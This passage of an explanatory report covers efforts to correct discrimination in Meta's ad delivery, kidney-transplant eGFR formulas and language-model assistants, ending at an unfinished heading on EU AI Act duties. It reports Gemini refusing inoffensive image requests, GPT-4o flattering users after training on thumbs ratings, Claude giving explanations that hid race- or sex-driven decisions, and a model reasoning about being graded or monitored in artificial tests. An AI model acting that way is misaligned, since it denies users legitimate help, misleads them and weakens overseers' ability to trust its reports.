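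That settlement dealt mainly with advertisers' choices. Later tests by ProPublica and outside researchers found that audiences were still skewed, partly because Facebook's own software decided who saw each advertisement.

Whenever Meta has space to show a user an advertisement, its software holds an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that the advertisements compete on their total value:

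total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a landlord's advertisement has a bid of 20 and a quality score of 0.10, and the software predicts a 2 per cent chance of a click from Emma and a 1 per cent chance from Tom. The total value is 20 × 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.50 for Emma and 20 × 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.30 for Tom. If the best rival advertisement has a total value of 0.40 in both auctions, only Emma sees the landlord's advertisement. If the software generally predicts more clicks from women, the landlord will get a female audience without asking for one.

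The US Department of Justice sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022 and settled immediately. The department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which makes the audience that sees a housing advertisement more similar to the audience that could have seen it.

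### How the Variance Reduction System works

The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. An impression is a single showing of an advertisement. For each group *g*, the system calculates two ratios:

eligible ratio *E*(*g*) = impressions of all advertisements seen by eligible people in *g* over 30 days ÷ the same total for all eligible people

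delivery ratio *D*(*g*) = impressions of this advertisement seen by people in *g* ÷ all its impressions

The variance is half the sum of the differences between them:

variance = ½ × Σ |*E*(*g*) − *D*(*g*)|.

Variance here means the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two sets of ratios match, not the variance of ordinary statistics.

Suppose an advertisement for a flat has an eligible audience of 100 women, who each saw 300 advertisements last month, and 100 men, who each saw 200. The women's eligible ratio is 30,000/50,000, or 0.60, and the men's is 0.40. If 720 of the advertisement's first 1,000 impressions go to women, the delivery ratios are 0.72 and 0.28, and the variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12, or 12 per cent. Meta would have to move 120 impressions from women to men to eliminate the variance, but moving 20 would reduce it to 10 per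 cent.

Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer based on the work of Imana and colleagues, that a fairness goal should not depend on earlier ad delivery. In one example, men make up half the audience, but the system aims to give them only 40 per cent of the impressions because they saw fewer advertisements in the past.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode. When the variance is too high, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a factor that raises or lowers the chance of winning an auction. In the landlord's case, a multiplier of 1.6 would raise the total value for Tom to 20 × 1.6 × 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.42, so he would see the ad for the flat. A multiplier of 0.7 would lower Emma's to 0.38, so she would not. Both changes reduce the variance, but only the first shows the ad to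 someone who would otherwise have missed it.

A machine-learning model chooses whether to adjust up or down. It receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance figures, but not the user's sex or race. The method can work only if that summary carries some information about sex and race, so the correction itself relies on proxies for them.

The targets rose in three stages, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out in a letter to the court. The table shows the minimum share of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions that had to stay within each limit.

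| Limit on variance | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

The final targets were slightly lower for the wider set of advertisements with at least 300 impressions. Even the strictest targets allow almost one advertisement in five to have a racial variance above 10 per cent.

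### An outside test of the system

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by buying advertisements. A housing label switches the VRS on, and Meta requires the label on housing advertisements, so the researchers could not run one without it for comparison. Instead, they ran advertisements for a hair product, golf, education, insurance and financial services, each with and without the label. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and White people and of women and men. Six advertisements, three audiences and separate tests for race and sex made 36 pairs.

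The racial variance was above 10 per cent in all 18 tests without the VRS. With it, the variance was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 tests without the VRS.

But with the VRS on, the advertisements reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02 per cent. Meta's software sets the bids within the advertiser's budget and does not report the adjustments, so a landlord advertising a flat would not know why the audience had shrunk.

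The test has three weaknesses. The researchers did not know Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the advertisements that ran with the VRS on, which could make the system look more successful than it was. A large error is less likely because their estimate of 42 per cent Black and 58 per cent White is close to the mix of voters whom Meta could match to accounts (43 and 57 per cent). The housing label may also trigger restrictions left over from the 2019 settlement, so the VRS may not account for all of the extra cost. Finally, the two copies of each advertisement went to separate audiences, where competition from other advertisers may have differed.

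Meta has voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit advertisements. Black users made up 43 to 44 per cent of the audience for the hair-product advertisement when Imana and colleagues labelled it as housing, 55 to 60 per cent when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, and 60 to 65 per cent when they gave it no label. This part of the test used only one advertisement, but it suggests that the voluntary version is much weaker than the court-supervised one.

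### A target that permits levelling down

Levelling down means making groups more equal by giving the better-served group less, with no gain for the other. Suppose an advertisement should reach women and men equally, but 600 women and 400 men see it once each. The variance is 10 per cent. If Meta stops showing it to 200 of the women, the variance falls to zero although no additional man sees it. This would count as complete success under the settlement, which sets no minimum number of people to reach.

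Something similar happened with the hair-product advertisement. In four of six comparisons, either between Black and White users or between women and men, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the correction not reduce total impressions, or having Meta share the cost with advertisers.

The target is also based on impressions rather than people. If 100 men see an advertisement for a flat once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the delivery ratios are equal. The variance can therefore be zero even though 100 times as many men as women learned about the flat.

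Another gap is that every advertisement above the minimum size counts equally. The researchers analysed about 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions. If Meta exempted the largest 19 per cent of them from the limit on racial variance, which is the share the housing target allows, 78.9 per cent of all impressions would not be subject to it. There is no evidence that Meta has done this, and housing advertisements may vary less in size.

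Imana and colleagues tested an alternative to the VRS, which was to split a $20 campaign into four $5 campaigns aimed separately at Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group than a single $20 campaign using the VRS. At least some of the cost of the VRS therefore seems avoidable.

Housing advertisers could not adopt this method themselves, because Meta does not let them target people by race or sex. Meta could split the budgets for them using its own estimates, but that would mean allocating money explicitly by race, whereas the VRS does not use an individual's race to set a bid. Equal budgets also do not guarantee equal audiences if some groups cost more to reach. Every advertisement would also need eight campaigns, one for each combination of the two sexes and the four racial categories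 that Meta uses.

### Removing race from the kidney formula

On 27 June 2022, the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for organ transplants in the United States, voted to ban race from the formulas used to assess candidates for a kidney transplant. The ban took effect a month later, according to an OPTN briefing paper.

These formulas calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), mainly from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A patient can generally start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20 or dialysis begins.

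From 1999, the widely used formulas also multiplied the result for Black patients. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that the original justification was higher average muscle mass among Black patients. Suppose a Black patient, Marcus, has an estimate of 18 before any adjustment for race. The table shows his estimate after each multiplier, assuming for simplicity that every formula starts from 18.

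| Formula | Increase for Black patients | Marcus's estimate | Qualifies for waiting time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race term | none | 18.0 | yes |
| MDRD | 21% | 21.8 | no |
| CKD-EPI with creatinine | 16% | 20.9 | no |
| CKD-EPI with creatinine and cystatin C | 8% | 19.4 | yes |

With the 21 per cent increase, Marcus would qualify only when his unadjusted estimate fell to 16.5 (20/1.21). If the estimate fell by 2 points a year, he would start waiting about 1.7 years later than he would without the race term. That is a substantial delay, given that patients typically wait three to five years for a kidney from a deceased donor.

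*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect in real records from 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. They reached the threshold of 20 sooner when the formula left out race.

### Giving back waiting time

The ban did not restore the waiting time that candidates had already lost. In December 2022 the board unanimously approved a remedy, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*. From January 2023, every transplant programme had a year to search its waiting list for Black candidates whose estimate had been above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it. The programme then had to apply for an earlier start date on each candidate's behalf, so patients did not have to find the error themselves.

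By June 2025, 21,119 kidney transplant candidates had received waiting-time credit, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026), a news report on a study by Khazanchi and colleagues. The median credit was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. One patient, Craig Merritt, got a kidney a few days after learning he would be credited with four years, according to the American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants*.

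Khazanchi and colleagues used data on 181,314 candidates to compare transplant rates after the policy began with the rates predicted from the earlier trend. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Their rate then slowly declined, but the rate for other candidates declined at the same pace, so this is not evidence that the effect was wearing off. Another event at the same time could have caused the initial increase, but only if it affected Black candidates much more than others.

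The study found no significant change in transplants for other candidates, although credit moves people up a queue without adding any kidneys. The estimate was a slight increase of 0.6 transplants per 1,000 listings. Black candidates made up 31.1 per cent of the people in the study, so if the number of transplants had been fixed, their gain would have meant roughly 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for everyone else. The finding is reassuring, but it does not prove that nobody waited longer.

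Many eligible people never received credit. At Northwestern Medicine in Illinois, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black candidates whom the national system had identified for review. Only 109 received credit, an average of 2.7 years each. Another 104 had no suitable laboratory results in the hospital's records, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and 9 had died. In two other single-hospital studies, 26 per cent and 54.3 per cent of candidates received credit.

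A patient whose records are missing may still have lost time. The test results may be at another clinic, and a hospital that helps patients search for them will grant more credit than one that checks only its own files. Obayemi and colleagues suggest giving patients a guide who helps them request old results, or requiring hospitals to document how they tried to help.

### The dispute over accuracy

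The credit restored lost time only if the old formula was wrong; otherwise, it gave Black candidates a head start. Obayemi and colleagues call the claim about muscle mass a misconception that led doctors to overestimate Black patients' kidney function for decades. If Coots and colleagues are right that the race term kept the estimates accurate, Marcus's kidneys probably worked about as well as those of a White patient with an estimate of 21, who would not have qualified for waiting time.

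Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want to give Black patients more transplants for the sake of equality. They object to doing so by underestimating kidney function, because doctors use the same estimate to diagnose kidney disease and choose drugs. A transplant queue has to rank patients, so a lower estimate can help someone waiting for an organ, but patients gain nothing from an unnecessary diagnosis or treatment.

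The evidence does not fully support either side. Zelnick and colleagues found that common estimates corresponded poorly to directly measured kidney function in Black patients, so a formula that is right on average can still be wrong for an individual such as Marcus. Including cystatin C in the formula also halved the race multiplier, from 16 to 8 per cent, so race was probably a proxy for something that a blood test can partly measure. Wider use of cystatin C would help future patients, but it could settle past claims only where the old records included it.

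Removing race from a formula does not always increase Black patients' access to treatment. Coots and colleagues describe new American equations for the risk of heart disease, which replace race with a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. Switching to them would make about 17 million fewer adults eligible for statins or blood-pressure drugs, and the reduction would affect a larger share of Black adults than White adults. The earlier equations overestimated everyone's risk, so some of these people may be better off without the drugs. A formula's effect on patients is a better guide to its fairness than whether it uses race.

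### Who set the new goals and who checked the results

The Justice Department and Meta negotiated the advertising targets between themselves. They chose a measure that Meta's engineers could calculate for every advertisement, but it leaves out the number of people reached and the cost to advertisers, the two outcomes that worsened in the outside test. It also covers only sex and race and, as Ebadolahi points out, ignores combinations of the two, so an advertisement could meet both targets without reaching most Black women.

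More people had a say in the kidney formula. Two professional bodies set up a task force of experts and patients in 2020, and some participants thought that removing race would sacrifice science to politics. OPTN then invited public comments before its board voted. The committee that helped develop the credit included Precious McCowan, a kidney recipient, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. This process made the argument about accuracy public before the rule changed, though it did not resolve it.

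Meta paid for an independent reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, subject to the U.S. Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta gave Guidehouse the number of impressions by group for each housing advertisement with at least 300 impressions, after adding random noise to protect privacy. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and compared the results with the targets. It ran no test advertisements and received no data on costs, so it could catch an error in Meta's arithmetic more easily than an error in the underlying figures. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five reports by the end of 2024.

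Transplant programmes certified their own reviews of their waiting lists, which is also a weak check. But OPTN's *6 month waiting time modification 1 year race neutral eGFR monitoring report* tracks patient outcomes, including how many Black candidates get transplants and how many die while waiting. Khazanchi and colleagues could study candidates across the country, whereas Imana and colleagues had to buy advertisements and infer what they could not observe.

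Court oversight of Meta was due to end on 27 June 2026. As of November 2025, the case record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* contained no request to extend it. On 9 July 2026, Meta's policies still had a rule on identifying advertisements in special categories such as housing, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks company policies. Neither source shows whether the VRS is still adjusting bids. Unless the court extended the agreement, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or report its results.

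### Repairing past harm

Meta denied any wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. In return for the new system, the Justice Department gave up its claims over past advertising, including any claim for damages. The settlement provided nothing for people who had missed housing advertisements.

Compensating people who had not been shown an advertisement would have been difficult, because they seldom knew it existed and Meta could not tell from its records who would have rented the flat. The kidney patients had dated test results and could be compensated with extra years of credited waiting time. The credit covers only people who were on the list before the formula changed, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. It came too late for candidates who had died, and it could not undo the extra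 years on dialysis for those who had already received a kidney.

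## Correcting assistants built on language models

Hospitals could remove race from the kidney formula because it was a single, visible multiplier. A language model has no such multiplier to remove, because it screens CVs with the same billions of weights it uses to write poems and explain tax forms. The company that runs an assistant, called the provider, can still change five things: the assistant's standing instructions, its training, its internal activity, the filtering of its outputs, and the uses the provider allows.

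### What each intervention changes

A provider can rewrite an assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, within hours and without changing the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, some answers to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of its own app, and worked on training later models to fix the problem. Companies that build their own products on the model usually write their own system prompts, so they would not get that change. An instruction can also cause bad answers, because nobody can foresee every request it will apply to.

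Further training changes the weights, so a correction reaches every product that uses the new version, but training takes longer. OpenAI made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Training can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. The provider can then restore an earlier version, which took OpenAI about a day in April 2025.

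Editing a model's internal activity means changing the numbers it computes while it reads a request. This requires no retraining, but it does require access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a closed model does not have. A crude edit can damage the model's other abilities.

An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer and can block it before the user sees it. Filters work better against open insults than against discrimination. If an assistant advises a woman to ask for a salary of £40,000, the answer contains nothing offensive to block, and the problem appears only when someone compares it with the £45,000 the assistant would have suggested to a man. A strict filter can also block answers to people who want to discuss discrimination they have suffered.

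Finally, the provider can forbid a use or switch off a feature. This works immediately, but it removes harmless uses along with the harmful ones.

### Instructions that failed in realistic hiring tests

An employer worried about bias would probably start by telling the assistant not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that such instructions almost eliminated racial and gender gaps in simple tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined whether these instructions still worked when the request looked more like real hiring.

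The researchers used real CVs from information technology workers and changed only the names and pronouns. Each model had to decide whether to interview the candidate. Every request included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. The results below are averages across the four instructions.

With simple requests, the racial gap in interview rates was less than 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The models also favoured women over men, generally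 by a smaller margin.

Small changes in the request had effects that an employer could hardly have predicted. When the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. (Here they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases in Meta's text about welcoming people from all backgrounds, since these might have caused the preference for Black and female candidates. The gaps stayed about the same size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favour of these candidates.

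The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, but none of its explanations mentioned either. It accepted one CV under the name Tamika Williams, reasoning that her technical skills would transfer from government work to a private company. It rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect bias.

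### Editing what the model computes

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the models from using race and sex at all. Each layer of a language model represents each piece of the text it reads as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can treat activations as points in space and look for a direction along which race varies.

To find it, Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number in the result by its typical spread and scaled the whole to a length of 1, which gave the direction *u*. They then calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along *u*. The edit replaces every activation *v* with

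*v′* = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*,

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction. Suppose that the average position is 4 for White names and 2 for Black names, so *b* is 3. An activation at 3.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 2.1 moves up by 0.9. Both end at 3, and nothing else about them changes. The researchers did this for race and sex in every layer and for every piece of text.

After the edit, the gaps in the four open-weight models were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from short, computer-written scenarios rather than CVs, so the edit also worked on a kind of text that was not used to build it. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved bias but worked poorly when the wording of the request changed.

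The edit also reduced bias based on some proxies for race other than names. When the researchers removed the names from CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Hiding names would not have prevented this, but the edit cut the gap to less than 2.5 points.

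The table shows how much ability the models lost, measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It also shows the share of all candidates the models accepted in the realistic test.

| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
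| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that can hardly explain all of Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point increase. Closing an 11-point racial gap by raising White candidates' acceptance rate to that of Black candidates would raise the average by only 5.5 points. The edit probably made this model more likely to accept candidates of any race, so an employer would have to check how many people it selects as well as who they are.

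When the edit set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. The researchers did not test the edit on any commercial model. They compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, and most of their requests had no detailed job description.

### Later evidence on the hiring gaps and the edits

Most of the newer models in the 2026 hiring test by Gao and colleagues also favoured Black names and women, which supports the direction of bias that Karvonen and Marks found. The researchers used neither instructions against bias nor descriptions of company culture, so they did not test whether realistic detail enlarges the gap.

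Even the direction of a measured bias may depend on which candidates a tester groups together. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit by An and colleagues with more than 360,000 randomised CVs, in which leading models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. An average over both sexes could show a preference for Black candidates even though Black men received lower scores.

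*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) tested similar edits on different tasks. A direction learned on one prediction task significantly reduced the effect of race on another in seven of eight combinations. But the method failed in a test on COMPAS data, possibly because other inputs were closely correlated with race. Most of the improvement came from weakening the direct effect of race, not effects that passed through other inputs. Such an edit might therefore do little for women whom a model rates lower because of career gaps.

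An edit can also change a model's answers without removing the information behind them. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports tests on Llama-2-7B, an old model. Before any edit, a separate classifier could recover a person's gender from the model's activations 78.1 per cent of the time. After a common edit that adds a direction to the activations, the model favoured words for the opposite gender in 92.6 per cent of cases, but the classifier could recover the original gender 99.3 per cent of the time. A new method reduced this to 63.3 per cent, but also lowered the classifier's accuracy in recovering the person's profession by 6.7 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks's edit works differently, so these figures may not apply to it. They still suggest checking an edited model on new kinds of request, where it might use the remaining information.

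*DSO* (2025), which tested edits against stereotypes linking gender and occupation, found that existing methods reduced bias only modestly in language models and lowered performance more than its own method did. The hiring result is promising, but it comes from a narrow set of models and decisions, so similar edits may not work as well elsewhere.

### Google's correction to pictures of people

Image generators often reproduce stereotypes, as Stable Diffusion did when it depicted most financial managers as White men. Google tried to avoid this in its assistant, Gemini, by making it show a range of people. In February 2024, three weeks after launching its image generation feature, Google had to stop Gemini from generating any images of people. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, announced this in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

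Google had paused Gemini's image tool by 22 February 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). Users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini had apparently refused to depict White people, according to Gizmodo (2024).

Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that, according to Google, its attempt to vary the people in the pictures made no exception for requests where variety was plainly wrong, and the model had become so cautious that it refused inoffensive requests. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* describes the first fault as a failure of tuning, which can include both further training and written instructions.

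Showing people of different races counteracts a stereotype when a user asks for a picture of a doctor without specifying race, but history largely determines the race of a German soldier in 1943. Google's correction treated these requests alike. Testers who used only requests such as "a doctor" would have judged it a success, so they also needed to include requests that required no correction. The refusals were a more direct failure of fairness, since a user who wanted a picture of a White family could get worse service than one who wanted a picture of a Black family.

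### Prejudice triggered by dialect

Training can remove the prejudice that people look for in a language model and leave other prejudice in place. Hofmann and colleagues showed this in 2024 by giving language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asking what the writers were like. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the models described African Americans fairly positively when a request mentioned them openly, but described writers much more negatively when only the dialect suggested their race. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback (people's judgements of which answers are better).

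A likely reason is that people who rate answers can recognise an insult to Black people and mark it down. They seldom see how the model would have treated the same message in another dialect, so they rarely notice a difference to correct.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version with the same meaning. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the African American English versions more negatively, and the difference grew when they rated both versions side by side, as they might when ranking job applicants.

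Naming the dialect in the request made the ratings even more unequal. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that models were more positive when race was explicit. The results differ perhaps because the label here named a way of speaking rather than a group of people. The increased inequality also means that developers have not removed all open prejudice.

The researchers then trained the model further to give the other version of each tweet the same rating it had given the standard English version. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared them side by side. Instructing the model to avoid bias helped in most cases, but the effect varied between runs.

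In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), editing the internals of six models reduced dialect bias somewhat more than instructions or a low-compute form of further training did, but much of the bias remained. Given a text in African American English and a choice of continuations, the edited models picked the one in the same dialect only 50 to 66 per cent of the time. A second measure, based on the probabilities the models assign to words, improved by only 7 to 21 per cent.

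There is less evidence about the newest models. Tonneau and colleagues' 2026 study, which included GPT-5.2, still found that dialect changed the advice models gave, though not every such difference is prejudice.

### How users' ratings become part of the goal

An assistant's reward signals are similar to the label that somebody chose for a scoring system. They are scores used in training to make some replies more likely than others. OpenAI combines several, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects what the assistant learns.

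OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. ChatGPT began to flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Changing the weight given to user ratings can change which reply training favours. In an invented example, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and user ratings 0.1, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. With the same scores but weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

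OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. After monitoring the live system for two days, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April, to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The problem here was flattery, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it harmed one protected group more than another. But training on user ratings can favour a majority's preferences over a minority's. Suppose that group A gives 90 per cent of the ratings and group B gives 10 per cent, and that 60 per cent of A's ratings favour a certain style of reply but only 20 per cent of B's do. Overall, 56 per cent of ratings favour that style, so training would promote it although most of group B dislikes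 it. If dissatisfied users then leave, their preferences count for even less in the next update.

That is an inference about what could happen. OpenAI did not publish ratings by group, although its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". The closest direct evidence concerns reward models, which learn from people's judgements to score replies during training. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a study in which these models were on average 4 per cent less accurate on texts in African American English and often scored them lower. This suggests that training can penalise a group's way of writing, but it does not show that the group's own ratings were too few. To find out, a provider would have to compare ratings between groups and train versions of the model that weight each group's ratings differently.

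### What providers report about discrimination

Developers publish system cards when they release new models. The bias section of the card for GPT-5.6, released in 2026, describes one test, adapted from Eloundou and colleagues, that compares the model's replies to users with different names. OpenAI used more than 600 requests and compared only typically male names with typically female ones. The test does not cover race or decisions about job applicants.

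OpenAI chose requests that had often led an older model, GPT-4o-mini, to give biased replies. Because these requests produce biased replies about ten times as often as ordinary ones, OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use, so a score of 4 per cent would become 0.4 per cent. But a newer model may fail on different requests, and dividing by ten would then understate its bias.

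Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had similar results on bias to its previous models. The bias chapter of another Anthropic system card has sections on political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark asks questions about people from different social groups to test whether a model relies on stereotypes when the text does not give the answer. This is more closely related to discrimination than the other two topics, but a model could answer every question correctly and still rank CVs unfairly.

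Providers already monitor deployed assistants for problems other than discrimination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have the model use tools, and continued checks on safety categories after launch. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also measured political bias in real ChatGPT responses and found it in fewer than 0.01 per cent of them. A monitor can often detect political slant in a single answer, but to find discrimination the provider would have to compare answers across users, or replay real requests under different names as Eloundou and colleagues did.

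Bias tests that replay real requests might also give a more accurate picture of how an assistant behaves than artificial tests do. OpenAI found that, in simulations based on real use, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored, but it did so much more often in some artificial tests.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against setting a fixed target, such as the four-fifths rule, for models that people can use in unforeseen ways. It recommends that developers disclose how they built a system and test it under different designs and inputs, so that others can judge its fairness in a particular setting. An employer could then test the assistant with its own job descriptions and instructions, since Karvonen and Marks found that these could change the result. Outside researchers would need data on how people use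 these products, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists access to users' logs as an unsolved problem.

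## What the law requires once a system is in use

European Union law requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to monitor them after the sale and correct them if they discriminate, but the EU has postponed most of these duties until December 2027. In the United States, federal agencies now oppose the rule on disparate impact, so enforcement is left mainly to states and private lawsuits.

### European duties after the sale

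The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications, decides who gets public benefits or rates people's credit. A provider develops such a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses it. A vendor of hiring software is a provider and its client is a deployer. Amsterdam would have been both for Smart Check.

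Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems in use. According to the law firm CMS, they must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. One requirement is to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. But the Act does not specify a measure of fairness or a maximum gap between groups, so a provider could report equal false discovery rates even if false positive rates differed widely.

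If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules, Article 20 requires the provider to fix, disable, withdraw or recall the system immediately. Under Article 26, a deployer that sees a risk to people's fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. A breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights, including the bans on discrimination, counts as a serious incident. The European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidelines that these reports let authorities take "timely corrective measures". The provider must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause, for example by retraining a faulty model.

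A 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents is easier to apply to an accident than to a statistical disparity. If a disparity could be due to chance, as in Smart Check's live pilot, it is hard to say when, or whether, the provider learned of a serious incident.

Article 15 of the Act also covers feedback loops. Providers of systems that continue to learn in use must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. A provider of policing software that behaves like the urn model could, for example, give less weight to records from heavily patrolled areas. The Act is less clear about a model that its vendor retrains once a year on that year's decisions. The same feedback loop occurs, but the vendor could argue that the system does not "continue to learn" because it stays fixed between retrainings.

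European data protection law normally forbids organisations to process data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation, which they may need to find a disparity. The original AI Act made an exception for correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, extends the exception to deployers and to other AI systems. Its example is risk-scoring tools for public permits, which can keep certain groups from using public services.

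The new Article 4a, published on EUR-Lex, allows this only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, are not enough. The organisation may not pass the data on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This works for a single correction but not for continuous monitoring, because an operator that has deleted its data must collect more to find out whether the correction lasted.

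### When the European duties begin

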